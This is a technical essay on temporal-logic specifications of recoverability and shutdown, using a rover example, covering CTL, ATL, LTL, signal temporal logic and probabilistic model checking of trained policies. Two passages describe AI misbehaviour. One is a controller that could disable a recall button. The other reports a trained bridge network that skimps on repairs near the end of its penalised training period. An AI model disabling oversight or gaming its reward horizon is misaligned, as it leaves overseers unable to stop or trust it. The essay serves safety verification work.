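One of Alur and colleagues' examples comes from a real project to verify a protocol that coordinates the memory of several processors. To exclude deadlocks, the engineers had required that it always be possible for a given processor *a* to read and to write eventually. In CTL, this means only that all the processors together could arrange it. The ATL version, AG (⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write), requires that processor *a* be able to get access no matter how the others behave. Alur and colleagues call the first "collaborative possibility" and the second "adversarial possibility". Only the adversarial kind carries over when a component is combined with others. If a rover has a docking strategy that works against every environment, it still has one after someone adds a second rover to the track. Proving only EF docked for the first rover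 alone doesn't guarantee that it can still dock after the second is added.

Module checking and ATL mark the same states for AG EF safe, but they differ for richer formulas. Jamroga and Murano showed this in *On Module Checking and Strategies* (2014), contrary to a common belief that module checking was a special case of ATL.

### How much wind to allow for

With unlimited wind, ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F docked is true only in the seven states where the rover is already in the dock, so the requirement is useless for a rover that has to leave it. A usable requirement needs a limit on the wind, which should be written into the model.

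Suppose that at most one move fails per trip. The state then needs a third entry to record whether the failure has already happened. If it has, no more moves can fail, so b ≥ x is enough. If it hasn't, the rover needs enough charge for x moves home and one failed attempt, so the condition outside the dock is b ≥ x + 1.

The backward search reaches the same answer one position at a time. From position 1, the homeward move either reaches the dock or fails, leaving the rover at position 1 with b − 1 units and no further failure possible. The rover can still get home after that failure only if b − 1 ≥ 1, so b ≥ 2. From position x, a successful move leads to (x − 1, b − 1) with a failure still possible, and a failed move leads to (x, b − 1) with no further failure possible. Both outcomes require b − 1 ≥ x, so b ≥ x + 1.

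Before any failure, 22 of the 42 combinations of position and charge are recoverable, compared with 27 when the best wind was good enough and 7 when the wind had no limit. The state (3,3) is among the 27 but not the 22, so the controller that turns back at 3 fails the stronger requirement. One that turns back at 2 meets it, since four moves and one failure use five of its six units, which leaves enough for a second failure. In general, k failures per trip require b ≥ x + k. Anyone who certifies the rover has to choose k, because it is part of the world model and the proof doesn't determine it.

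All this also assumes that whoever steers the rover knows its exact position and charge. If players see only part of the state, no algorithm can check ATL formulas in general, according to Alur and colleagues.

### Naming the rescuer

Even AπG ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F docked guarantees only that a strategy exists. Someone still has to find the strategy and have it running when trouble starts. On a finite table this is easy, because the moves that the backward search stores as evidence already form a controller. For a system with continuous states, finding a backup controller is a separate problem, which a later section covers.

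Once there is a backup controller β, we can include it in the requirement by giving it its own relation Rβ, as Baral and Zhao did for π. The formula AπG AβF docked then means that if β takes over at any moment while π is running, the rover eventually docks on every path that the wind allows.

This is usually stricter than requiring that some strategy exists, because real backups are not optimal. A backup that heads straight for the dock needs b ≥ x + 1, the minimum for any strategy. A backup that first spends two units locating the dock needs b ≥ x + 3. With that backup, the controller that turns back at 2 fails, because it has four units left at position 2 and the backup needs five. It would have to turn back at 1 to pass. Improving the backup can therefore extend the main controller's range without changing the main controller.

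The formula also has the advantage of containing no E. Kupferman and Vardi prove that module checking and ordinary model checking give the same answer for formulas with only universal quantifiers, because removing some of the environment's options can't make such a formula false. If the engineers have allowed for more wind than there is, the rover turns back earlier than it needs to, but the guarantee still holds. A formula with EF can be true in the model but false in reality, because the calm path that made it true may never occur in the real weather.

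AπG AβF safe seems the right reading for the "stop" button in the AI Act, because the procedure behind the button is fixed in advance and the person who presses it won't search for a better one. AπG EF safe suits an earlier stage, when designers want to know whether a controller could be made recoverable. If it is false, the controller can reach a state from which no backup can bring it to safety.

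The table lists the readings, using "wind" for everything the controllers don't decide. A guarantee from a named backup implies that a strategy exists, and a strategy implies that a possible path exists, but neither converse holds.

| Who chooses the way back | Formula | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, in the best wind, after any moves at all | AG EF safe | Nothing the machine can do rules out a return |
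| Anyone, in the best wind | AπG EF safe | The controller never gives up the last possible way back, though using it may take luck |
| The controller itself, in the best wind | AπG EπF safe | The controller always has a possible way back on its own paths (strong cyclic); in a deterministic closed loop, it keeps returning |
| The controller itself, in any wind | AπG AπF safe | The controller keeps returning, whatever the wind does |
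| Whoever has the right strategy, in any wind | AπG ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F safe, or AπG EP AπF safe | The right moves will always bring the system back |
| The backup controller β, in any wind | AπG AβF safe | Handing over to β at any moment brings the system back |

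## What linear-time logic cannot say, and the formulas used in its place

No LTL formula, however long, is equivalent to AG EF safe, so an engineer whose tools accept only LTL cannot express this property. The proof needs only a system with two states.

A system starts in state s0, where p is false, and can stay there or step to s1. In s1, p is true, and the system stays there forever. AG EF p holds because p can be made true in one step from s0 and is already true in s1. Without the step from s0 to s1, the system can only stay in s0, so AG EF p is false.

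An LTL formula can't go from true to false in this way. It holds for a system when all the system's paths satisfy it, and whether a path satisfies it depends only on the labels along that path. The smaller system has one path, s0 forever, and the larger system has that path too. Any LTL formula that is true of the larger system is therefore true of the smaller one. AG EF p is true of the larger system but false of the smaller one, so no LTL formula is equivalent to it. The computer scientist Mike Gordon teaches the proof in this form.

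The argument applies to any logic where a formula is checked on one path at a time and holds for a system when it holds on all of the system's paths, so extending LTL with operators for the past or for clock time doesn't help. But the proof only rules out a single formula that works for every system. There may still be a formula that works for a given rover, and the better substitutes below all rely on this.

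### Removing behaviour

In practice, a safety filter can delete a step in the same way. The rover that may wait or make any move that keeps b ≥ x satisfies both G ¬stranded and AG EF docked. If someone adds a filter that blocks all driving when the battery is down to two units, to keep the battery from running flat, the rover can still go through (0,6), (1,5), (2,4) and (3,3) to (2,2). The filter then stops it there for good, two moves from the dock with exactly the charge it needs to reach it.

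The filter only removed paths, so every LTL property of the unfiltered rover still holds, including G ¬stranded and even G (b ≥ x). AG EF docked no longer holds, but an engineer who reran a full set of LTL checks after installing the filter would see them all pass again.

Training can narrow a controller's choices in the same way. If a controller may either wait or drive home at (2,4), and further training with a penalty on movement leaves only waiting, then AπG EπF docked becomes false. But AπG EF docked stays true, because its E ranges over the machine's moves, which training doesn't change. Narrowing the controller can only reduce the set of states where EF docked must hold. The filter does more damage because it sits between the motors and anyone driving the rover, including the operator, so it removes steps from R as well as Rπ.

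(Real training rarely just removes behaviour. It usually also makes the network choose some actions that it didn't choose before, and a new step can break LTL properties too.)

Removing steps can also repair recoverability. Forbidding the moves that violate b ≥ x made AG EF docked true. Since a deletion can make AG EF safe either true or false, the formula has to be checked again after every change to the set of possible steps.

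### A test for translating CTL into LTL

In 1988 Clarke and Draghicescu found a general test for whether a CTL formula has an equivalent in LTL. As Katoen (2007) states it in *CTL, LTL and CTL∗*, the test is to delete all the path quantifiers and check whether the resulting LTL formula is equivalent to the original. If it isn't, no LTL formula is.

Deleting the quantifiers from AG EF p leaves GF p. The two formulas are not equivalent, because in the two-state system with both steps AG EF p is true but the path that stays in s0 forever violates GF p. By the test, no LTL formula is therefore equivalent to AG EF p. Deleting the quantifiers from AG AF p also leaves GF p, but these two formulas are equivalent. A program can make this comparison for any CTL formula, so Boker and Shaulian, in *Automaton-Based Criteria for Membership in CTL*, describe the 1988 result as an algorithm.

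Some formulas fail the test although they contain no E. Removing the path quantifiers from AF AG p leaves FG p, and Katoen shows that the two differ using a system with three states. In the first state p is true, and the system can stay there or step to the second, where p is false. From the second it must go to the third, where p is true forever. Every path either stays in the first state or ends in the third, so FG p holds. But AF AG p is false, because a system that stays in the first state forever could always step to the second, so it never reaches a state where AG p is true. For a rover, FG docked means that it eventually docks and never leaves again, while AF AG docked means that it eventually reaches a state in which it is docked and can't leave.

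CTL cannot express FG p, which matters for shutdown requirements because "the machine eventually switches off and stays off" is FG off. Katoen sketches a proof that uses a series of pairs of systems. FG p is true of one system in each pair and false of the other, but no CTL formula of length n or less distinguishes the two systems in the nth pair. Any CTL formula of length n therefore gives the wrong result for one of them. Kupferman and Vardi point out that FG p also cannot be expressed by the fixed-point formulas that a checker can evaluate one after another, as it does with the two passes for AG EF safe.

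Nobody yet has a general procedure for the reverse question, whether a given LTL formula has an equivalent in CTL. The latest progress, *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with Past and LTL* (Benerecetti, Della Monica and colleagues, 2026), gives a procedure for CTL extended with past operators. Determining when those operators can be eliminated remains a problem. The gap may matter less to engineers than to theorists. Boker and Shaulian quote a claim that the vast majority of properties used in practice can be written in both logics, but recoverability is not one of them.

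### Four formulas on the rover

LTL formulas range over the paths of the closed loop, so the fair comparison is with AπG EF docked, whose outer quantifier ranges over the same paths.

**GF docked** means the same as AπG AπF docked, so it is stronger than AπG EF docked, and the rover that waits at (2,4) violates it. Its drawback for testing is that no finite recording can violate it, since the rover might still return however long it has been away.

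**Return within T steps** removes this drawback by adding a deadline. The LTL formula is G (docked ∨ X docked ∨ XX docked ∨ …), with T nested X's in the last term. It is even stronger than GF docked. The controller that turns back at 3 reaches the dock five steps after it reaches (1,5), so it satisfies the formula with T = 5 but not with T = 4.

A recording can violate this formula, but the violation comes late. The controller that turns back at 4 leaves the dock on its first move and passes the point of no return, (4,2), on its fourth. With T = 5, the deadline expires after six moves, when the rover has just stopped at (2,0) with an empty battery. A rover that needs longer trips needs a larger T, which delays the violation further. With T = 100, it would come 95 steps after the rover had stopped.

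**G (b ≥ x)** requires the rover to stay in its recoverable set. For this rover, it is equivalent to AπG EF docked, because b ≥ x holds in exactly the states where EF docked holds. The rover that waits at (2,4) satisfies the formula. The formula is violated at (4,2), two moves before the battery runs out. A monitor that checks one move ahead could prevent the violation by blocking the move outward from (3,3).

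This doesn't contradict the proof, because somebody worked out the fact about branching beforehand and put it into the formula as a label. The label is only right for the steps it was computed from. With the filter that blocks driving at two units or less, the last move into the dock has to start with at least three, so the recoverable states outside the dock are those with b ≥ x + 2. The old formula G (b ≥ x) would still allow (2,2), which is no longer recoverable.

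Computing the exact set is usually too hard for continuous systems, so a later section covers ways of finding part of it. Using only part of the set in the formula makes the requirement stronger than necessary but still guarantees recoverability, while using a set that is too large does not guarantee it.

The table adds the plain ban on forbidden states for comparison.

| Formula | Compared with AπG EF docked | Rover that waits at (2,4) | Controller that turns back at 4 |
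|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬stranded | weaker | true | violated after 6 moves |
| GF docked | stronger | false | false, but never visibly violated |
| Return within 5 steps | stronger | false | violated after 6 moves |
| G (b ≥ x) | equivalent, for this rover | true | violated after 4 moves |

### Signal temporal logic and its margin

A real rover's position and charge vary continuously, and engineers usually want to know by how much it met a requirement. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a linear-time logic for this purpose, in 2004. Its basic statements compare quantities, as in b − x ≥ 0, and its temporal operators include time intervals. For example, F[0,5] p means p holds at some moment within the next five time units.

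Besides true or false, an STL formula has a numerical margin on each recorded signal (often called its robustness). Four rules define it:

- The margin of f ≥ 0 at a given moment is the value of f at that moment.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" the larger.
- G takes the smallest margin over its interval, and F the largest.

The signal satisfies the formula if the margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. The margin also measures tolerance to change. If the margin is 2, the formula stays true as long as every compared quantity changes by less than 2.

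For G (b − x ≥ 0), the margin is the smallest value of b − x over the drive. It is 2 for the controller that turns back at 2, 0 for the one that turns back at 3, and −2 for the one that turns back at 4. The first controller's margin of 2 means it has enough charge for two failed moves per trip, as the previous section showed.

Engineers who train controllers use the margin as a reward, or as part of the loss that training minimises, often with smooth substitutes for "smallest" and "largest" so that small changes to the network's weights have a usable effect. After training, search programs look for starting conditions and disturbances that drive the margin below zero. In both uses a number is more helpful than a verdict, because it shows which of two failing controllers is closer to passing. (It can't be the only goal, though. A rover that never leaves the dock has a margin of 6.)

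But STL evaluates one signal at a time, so it has the same limit as LTL. A system's margin is the lowest margin of any signal it can produce, so removing a possible signal can never lower the system's margin. Deleting the step from s0 to s1 would therefore leave any STL margin unchanged or higher, even though it would make recovery impossible.

Suppose the rover must always return to the dock within five steps, written G F[0,5] (−x ≥ 0). The margin depends on how close the rover comes to the dock in each five-step window. A rover that waits at (2,4) forever has a margin of −2, because it stays two places from the dock. The controller that turns back at 4 also has a margin of −2, because it runs out of charge at position 2. The first rover has twice the charge it needs to get home and the second has none, but training on this margin would treat them as equally bad. Replacing −x with b − x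 separates them, but only because someone has already put the recoverable set into the formula.

### Lamport's method for one system at a time

Leslie Lamport found a way to prove recoverability in TLA, the linear-time logic he developed, without calculating the recoverable set or adding E to the logic. In TLA, a formula Π describes the system by giving its starting states, its permitted steps and possibly some fairness conditions. *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) defines "always possibly P" to mean that every finite beginning of a permitted path has a permitted continuation in which P is true at some moment. For a system with no fairness conditions, this is the same as AG EF P.

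The method depends on the closure of a formula, written C(Π). A path belongs to C(Π) if each of its finite beginnings could be continued to a path that satisfies Π. Suppose Π describes a rover that keeps b ≥ x and visits the dock infinitely often. The path that waits at (2,4) forever violates Π but belongs to C(Π), because at each moment the rover could still return to the dock and visit it regularly from then on. If Π instead allows any move but still requires the dock visits, the path into (4,2) is not in C(Π), because no continuation after the fourth move satisfies Π.

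Lamport calls a system description "machine closed" if its fairness conditions don't rule out any finite beginning that the step rules permit. Its closure is then just the starting states and the step rules.

Proposition 2 of the paper connects closure with possibility. If C(Π) implies C(C(Π) ∧ GF P), then P is always possible in Π. In other words, suppose we demand that P be true infinitely often. If this demand excludes no finite beginning that the system could produce, then P can always still happen. (The proposition also requires that ¬P be a safety property in the narrow sense, which is automatic when P depends on a single state.)

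Proving this premise directly would mean working out the closure of a formula containing GF P, which is generally hard. Lamport instead adds a helper condition. One chooses some of the system's steps, M, and a fairness condition on them, and shows two things:

1. If a path obeys the system's rules, takes only M steps from some moment on, and satisfies the fairness condition, then P is true on it infinitely often.
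2. These additional demands exclude no finite beginning.

The first is an ordinary linear-time statement. The second follows from a general theorem in the paper whenever every M step is permitted and the fairness conditions concern only M steps.

For the rover that keeps b ≥ x, let M be "move one place towards the dock". The fairness condition is that if an M step stays possible, the rover eventually takes one. A path that takes only M steps from some moment on brings the rover to the dock, because each move lowers x by one and b ≥ x guarantees enough charge for the moves. The rover then stays in the dock, where no M step is possible, so P is true from then on. Every M step is permitted, since it lowers b and x together or refills the battery. Both conditions hold, so the rover can always still reach the dock.

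If the rover may make any move, the first condition fails. From (4,2), the M steps lead through (3,1) to (2,0), where no M step is possible. The fairness condition then requires nothing more, and the rover never docks.

The helper condition describes one way in which any drive could end well. It doesn't predict what the rover will do, so the proof holds even if the rover waits at (2,4) forever. The second requirement is needed because one could otherwise take "the rover always comes home" as the helper condition and prove any position recoverable, including (4,2).

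This method also works when there are too many states to search. In Lamport's example, two integers x and y start at 0. Each step changes x by one or, if x is 0, may instead change y by one. To prove that y = 17 can always be reached, he lets M move x towards 0 and then y towards 17. The system has infinitely many states, but the proof needs only a few facts about single steps.

Lamport proves that the method is complete, provided that one can express and prove the necessary facts about single steps. The proof takes M to be the steps that reduce the distance to P, meaning the smallest number of steps needed to reach it. On a finite table, this distance is the round number that the backward search assigned to each state, so the search also yields a helper condition.

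Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, gives a shorter version, in which it is enough to prove that the system together with some machine-closed fairness condition satisfies GF P. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) shows why fairness helps in finite systems. It proves that, under strong fairness, a liveness property holds exactly when its goal always stays reachable. Strong fairness means that any step that becomes available infinitely often also happens infinitely often. A strongly fair rover would eventually try every way out of each state it keeps returning to, and if the dock is always reachable, one of these must lead there.

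This gives an LTL formula for recoverability, "if the path is strongly fair, then GF safe", but only for one particular system, because the fairness condition has to name that system's steps. In the two-state example, the condition includes "if the system is in s0 infinitely often, it takes the step to s1 infinitely often". After the deletion, the only remaining path violates this condition, so the formula is trivially true even though p can no longer be reached. As with the filter, someone has to rewrite the formula whenever the steps change.

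### Relative liveness

In work on automata, the same idea is called relative liveness. In *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions*, Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper call a property a relative liveness property of a system if every finite beginning of the system's paths can continue, within the system, to a path that has the property. They also say that the system satisfies such a property "within fairness". If the system has no fairness conditions, GF safe is a relative liveness property exactly when AG EF safe holds. F safe wouldn't work in place of GF safe, because a beginning that had already visited the dock would satisfy it whatever came next.

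Their example is a server that answers each request with a result if a resource is free and a rejection if it is locked. After a lock, the server may reject requests forever, so GF result is false. But it always remains possible to free the resource, so the server satisfies GF result within fairness. In a faulty version, nothing can free the resource once it is locked, so GF result fails even within fairness. The first server resembles the rover that waits at (2,4), and the faulty one resembles a rover at (4,2).

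Relative liveness is defined for any LTL formula, so it can express "the rover can always begin visiting the dock and the workshop in turn, forever". Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper prove that checking it is PSPACE-complete in general, so the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, whereas the two passes for AG EF safe take linear time.

They also prove that fairness can always turn such a possibility into a certainty, though the system may need extra memory. Consider a machine that prints a or b at each step. At every point it can still print a twice in a row, but it can also alternate a and b forever without violating fairness. If the machine stored its last letter, "print a after a" would be a separate step, and fairness would ensure that it eventually happens.

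They show that checking a simplified model can give the wrong answer. If the model hides the locking and freeing, the correct server and the faulty one become identical. The simplified model satisfies GF result within fairness, as the correct server does, but the faulty server does not. They prove that the answer carries over if the simplification preserves, in a precise sense, what can still happen after each beginning.

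### Whether possibility is worth proving

Lamport found a way to prove possibility properties, but he doesn't think a system should ever have to satisfy one. In a note on the publication page for *Proving Possibility Properties*, he gives the example of a cash machine. The real requirement, he argues, is that a customer who presses the right buttons must receive the money, which is a linear-time property. People may say instead that it should be possible for a customer to withdraw money, but he replies that this is also possible for a customer without an account, if a meteorite hits the machine.

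Lamport does see a use for possibility in checking models. If a model of the cash machine and its user doesn't allow the user to press a button, the model is wrong, even if it satisfies every requirement. Lamport learned this from Bob Kurshan, who regularly used his model checker for such tests. In his 2025 book, Lamport still holds that, for reasoning about the system itself, knowing that something might happen has almost no practical use without knowing how probable it is.

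Moshe Vardi objects to branching time on practical grounds. He finds CTL unintuitive, and students who write AG AF when they mean AG EF support his view. He also argues that CTL is unsuited to reasoning about a system part by part and to methods that combine proof with testing. Both problems appeared in earlier sections, where a second rover on the track could destroy a possibility proved for the first one alone, and no single recording could refute AG EF safe.

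Industry mostly favored linear-time logic. Vardi's *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* recounts how the chip industry began work on a standard specification language in 2000. There were four candidates and a fierce debate over linear and branching time. The resulting standard, PSL, is LTL with regular expressions, clocks and resets, plus a branching-time extension included as an acknowledgement to IBM, whose own language was branching-time. In 2009 Edmund Clarke, who helped invent CTL, wrote in an email that he no longer wanted to be considered a proponent of branching-time logic.

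The meteorite is a good objection to some readings of AG EF safe. With unlimited wind, EF docked is true at (3,3) only because the wind might happen to stay calm, and an operator can't make use of that. The objection is much weaker when the person who needs the possibility also controls it. An operator who can bring the rover home from (2,4) has a real capability, even if she never uses it, and she loses it at (4,2). The probability that she will call the rover back doesn't measure this capability, because she hasn't decided yet and wants to remain free to decide. She needs ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F docked, which is true when her choices can get the rover docked whatever the wind does. The strategy formulas also still hold when a second rover is added, which answers part of Vardi's complaint.

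Lamport's treatment of the cash machine also works well for a rover with a recall button. Suppose the model allows a press at any moment, and a press hands control to the backup controller β. Then G (press ⇒ F docked) is true exactly when AπG AβF docked is, because the model's paths include a press at every possible moment. The first formula is plain LTL, and if a deadline replaces F, a single recording of a press followed by a late arrival can refute it.

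The formula is dangerously weak if the main controller can disable the button, because it holds trivially on every path where the controller does so before any press. Deleting all presses from the model also makes the formula true, just as any deletion preserves an LTL property. The specification therefore also needs G (button works), where "button works" labels the states in which a press is a possible step. Lamport (1998) observes that the requirement that an action be available in every state is an ordinary safety property. As with b ≥ x, the information about branching is now in a label, and somebody has to make sure that the label is right.

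For a finished machine with a known backup, the two LTL formulas are probably the better specification, since engineers can test them with the tools they already have. They don't help a designer who hasn't built a backup yet and wants to know whether one could exist, or an owner who wants to be able to add a better one later. For both, the E in the formula stands for a controller that somebody may still write.

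## Possibility and probability when policies or environments are random

We can use E and A to state whether the wind can stop the rover from getting home, but not how often it does. If one move in ten fails, an operator will want to know the rover's chance of getting home, and a requirement can set a minimum for that chance, such as 99 percent.

A Markov chain is a transition system in which the probability of each step depends only on the current state, and the probabilities of the steps out of each state add up to 1. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions. In each state, the controller picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next states. Fixing a controller that depends only on the current state leaves only chance to determine each step, so the closed loop is a Markov chain.

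*A logic for reasoning about time and reliability* (Hansson and Jonsson, 1994) extends CTL to Markov chains to express properties such as "service follows a request within two seconds with a probability of at least 98 percent." Its logic, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), replaces A and E with an operator P that carries a probability threshold. P≥p(F safe) is true in a state if the probability of reaching a safe state from there is at least p. As in CTL, formulas can be nested.

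To check P≥0.9(F docked), a model checker first searches backwards from the dock and assigns probability 0 to every state the search does not reach. For each remaining state outside the dock, the probability of docking is the average of the probabilities in the next states, weighted by how likely each step is. This gives one linear equation for each of these states. The checker solves the equations together and labels the states where the probability of docking is at least 0.9. Hansson and Jonsson's algorithms use a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the size of the formula and the chain.

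### "Above zero" in place of "some path"

The nearest match to EF safe is P>0(F safe), and the two are equivalent in a Markov chain with countably many states. A path that reaches a safe state does so in finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the product of those probabilities is also positive. According to *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010), Hansson and Jonsson explained their own version of EF this way.

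Similarly, AG becomes P=1(G …) because any path that breaks the condition does so after finitely many steps. AG EF safe therefore becomes P=1(G P>0(F safe)). In *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, Katoen uses the term "qualitative PCTL" for the part of PCTL whose only probability thresholds are "above zero" and "exactly 1".

AF has no such match. When failed moves use no charge, the path on which the rover stays at (2,2) forever makes AF docked false, even though that path has probability zero.

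### Why a finite chain that can always return does return

In a Markov chain with finitely many states, AG EF safe holds exactly when the chain visits safe states infinitely often with probability 1.

If AG EF safe is false, some path leads to a state from which no safe state is reachable. The chain has a probability above zero of following that path and then never visiting a safe state again, so the probability that it visits safe states infinitely often is below 1.

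Now suppose AG EF safe is true and the chain has n states. From every reachable state, a shortest route to safety has at most n − 1 steps, and the chain follows it with positive probability. Let ε be the smallest of these probabilities, which is above zero because there are only finitely many. In any block of n consecutive moments, the chain visits a safe state with probability at least ε, whatever happened before. The probability that it misses k blocks in a row is at most (1 − ε)^k, which approaches zero as k grows. This holds from every moment on, so the chain visits safe states infinitely often with probability one.

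Randomness thus replaces the fairness assumptions in the earlier sections. The proof depends only on which probabilities are zero, so the result for a finite chain is the same whether moves fail one time in ten or nine times in ten.

Many trained networks output a probability for each action, and the usual formula for these probabilities, the softmax, never gives exactly zero. Suppose such a network drives the rover in calm weather and gives each wrong move a chance of one in a billion. Every move the battery allows is then a step of the closed loop, including the one from (3,3) to (4,2). From every state it can get into, the rover can reach a state with no way home, and it never leaves the set of such states. By the same argument as in the proof, it ends up stranded with probability 1. Always taking the most probable action, as COOL-MC does when it loads a network, removes the problem, but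 only if the deployed rover does the same.

### A walk that can always return and usually doesn't

The theorem fails when there are infinitely many states. One example is a random walk on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … that steps away from 0 with probability 0.7 and towards it with probability 0.3, except that from 0 it always steps to 1. State 0 is reachable from every state n by taking n steps towards it, so AG EF 0 is true.

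Let r be the probability of ever reaching 0 from 1. The walk either steps straight to 0, or it steps to 2 and must then come down one place twice, each time with probability r. So

r = 0.3 + 0.7r²

which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. The right one is 3/7. To see this, let r_k be the probability of reaching 0 from 1 within k steps. It starts at r_0 = 0, and r_(k+1) is at most 0.3 + 0.7r_k². If r_k is at most 3/7, this bound is again 3/7, so no r_k ever exceeds it. (It is the smallest fixed point again, as in the backward search for EF.)

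Starting from 1, the walk therefore has probability 4/7 of never returning to 0, although a return remains possible at every step. Starting from n, the probability of return is (3/7)ⁿ. These probabilities have no positive lower bound, and the proof for finite chains relied on such a bound.

If the walk is capped at 100, so that it stays put when it would step further, the chain is finite and the return is certain. But the average time to get from 1 to 0 is then more than 10³⁷ steps. A designer who simplifies an unbounded model this way can prove that the system returns, but the return takes far too long to be useful, so it is usually wise to put a deadline on the F as well.

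### Noise that makes every policy pass

With continuous states, checking only whether the probability of reaching a safe state is above zero can fail to distinguish between policies. Engineers often model disturbances by adding Gaussian noise w to the next state, s′ = f(s, a) + w. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so if the noise acts on every quantity in the state, the next state has a probability above zero of landing in any given set of positive volume, whatever the current state and action.

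So P>0(F safe) is true in every state under every policy, provided that the safe set has positive volume. Suppose the noise in the rover's position has a standard deviation of one centimetre, and the rover is a metre from the dock with an empty battery. In the model, the rover still has a positive probability, smaller than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, of landing in the dock at the next step. As with Lamport's meteorite, this possibility has nothing to do with the motors. It comes from the noise in the model's equations.

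The ban on forbidden states has the opposite problem. If the forbidden set has positive volume, every policy can enter it, so P=1(G ¬forbidden) is false for every policy. The two remedies are to truncate the noise at a realistic size or to use a probability threshold well away from 0 and 1.

### The rover when one move in ten fails

When a move fails, the earlier rover stays in place but still uses a unit of charge. Suppose each move fails with probability 0.1. To get home from position x with b units of charge, the rover needs at least x successful moves in b attempts. The table shows the probability that it gets them.

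| Position | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 | b = 5 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.999999 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.972 | 0.9963 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.9477 | 0.9914 | 0.9987 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6561 | 0.9185 | 0.9842 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5905 | 0.8857 |

From (3,3), all three moves must succeed, so the rover's chance of docking is 0.9³ = 0.729. From (2,4), it docks unless at least three of its four attempts fail, so its chance is 0.9963. EF docked is true in both states, but only (2,4) of the two meets a threshold of 0.99. That threshold shrinks the recoverable set from 27 states to 17, including the seven in the dock.

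These probabilities are for a rover that heads straight home, which is the best it can do. As with E and A, it matters whose choices the operator covers. Pmax denotes the probability under the best policy, and Pπ denotes the probability under the present controller. The counterpart of AπG ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F docked is then Pπ≥p(G Pmax≥q(F docked)). The inner operator picks out the states from which the best policy docks with probability at least q, and the outer operator requires the present controller to stay in those states with probability at least p.

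Setting p to 1 is too strict for a rover that uses its battery outside the dock. One failure at (2,4) leads to (2,3), where the chance of getting home is 0.972, and two more lead to (2,1), where it is zero. So both thresholds have to be below 1. For a single trip home from (2,4) with q = 0.9, the rover stays in good states with probability 0.9882. This is less than its chance of getting home, 0.9963, because one run in a hundred passes through (2,2), and 81 percent of those runs still reach the dock. Under the nested formula, these successful runs are violations. The owner can decide whether they should be, but an owner who may have to recall the rover at any moment would probably want them counted.

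Even if the rover is likely to get home from each state, it may be unlikely to survive a whole deployment. For simplicity, suppose that moves fail only on the way home and that the rover turns back at (2,4) on every trip. It survives 100 trips with probability 0.9963¹⁰⁰, about 69 percent, and 1,000 trips with probability 2.5 percent. Over an endless deployment it strands itself with probability 1, as it would with any fixed positive chance of failure per trip. Meeting a positive threshold on "never stranded" therefore requires a time limit or a failure rate that keeps falling. The per-state probability is enough for an operator who will recall the rover once, but an owner who sends it out every day needs the probability over the whole deployment.

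### Checking trained policies

For finite models, checking such thresholds on a trained network is now routine. COOL-MC loads the network and passes the resulting chain to Storm, a decade-old probabilistic model checker (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). Storm can also compute the best and worst probabilities over all policies, which shows how far the network falls short of the best.

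In the sepsis model, Gross found that the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 under the worst treatment policy to 0.8751 under the best, and the trained network reached 0.8751. For the trained bridge controller, Gross computed a 3.55 percent probability that some bridge fails within 20 years, compared with zero under the best policy. The deterioration rates are partly invented, so the comparison matters more than the exact numbers. When Gross altered the network's input so that the year always appeared to be one of the last four, the probability of failure rose to 7.5 percent. The network had apparently learned to skimp on repairs near the end of the training period, because a collapse after that period is not penalized. A rover trained on four-move practice runs would have the same fault.

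Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, tested networks that had not been trained. Two large language models wrote the numerical weights directly from a description of the task. In all 18 runs on three small environment models, Storm found that the first network reached the best possible probability.

Two later tests are more instructive for recoverability. One of the models is a taxi with a small fuel tank. The language models had written its networks for the goal F (two jobs done), and Gross checked the same six networks on three jobs. Four finished the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. Like F safe without a G in front, the original formula is satisfied once the second job is done and places no condition on what happens afterwards.

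The other test required that, until both jobs were done, the taxi never have less than four units of fuel while carrying a passenger. One network met this requirement with probability 1 although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 percent of the states, because the taxi never reached most of the others. Editing the weights to match a list of optimal actions raised that share to 98.4 percent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After one more round of editing, with Storm's result in the prompt, the probability returned to 1. The share of optimal actions is therefore a poor substitute for checking the closed loop. These tests were small, though, with at most 16,496 states in a model and two hidden layers of 32 neurons in a network.

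Where the model is too big to build, engineers can sample it. *SMC-ES* (2026) alternates between searching for a policy and testing it on random scenarios, and it stops when a round of tests finds no violation. The reasoning behind such tests is simple. If a policy violated its constraints in at least 1 percent of scenarios, 459 independent runs without a violation would have a probability below 1 percent. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states. But each run yields one path, and a nested formula asks for a probability in every state along it, so a tester would have to start a fresh batch of runs from each of those states. (Predicate abstraction, which a later section covers, groups states instead and has a probabilistic version.)

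### Building a policy to meet a nested threshold

One can also compute a policy that satisfies the formula instead of checking a finished one. This is harder because the same policy has to work for both the inner and outer operators, whereas a checker evaluating a nested formula on an MDP often uses a separate policy for each operator. Finding a policy that satisfies a given PCTL formula is NP-complete even when only memoryless, deterministic policies are allowed.

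*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) solves the problem for a part of PCTL called Continuing PCTL. It allows nested thresholds, but its only temporal operator is a restricted "weak until". The formula p W q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does.

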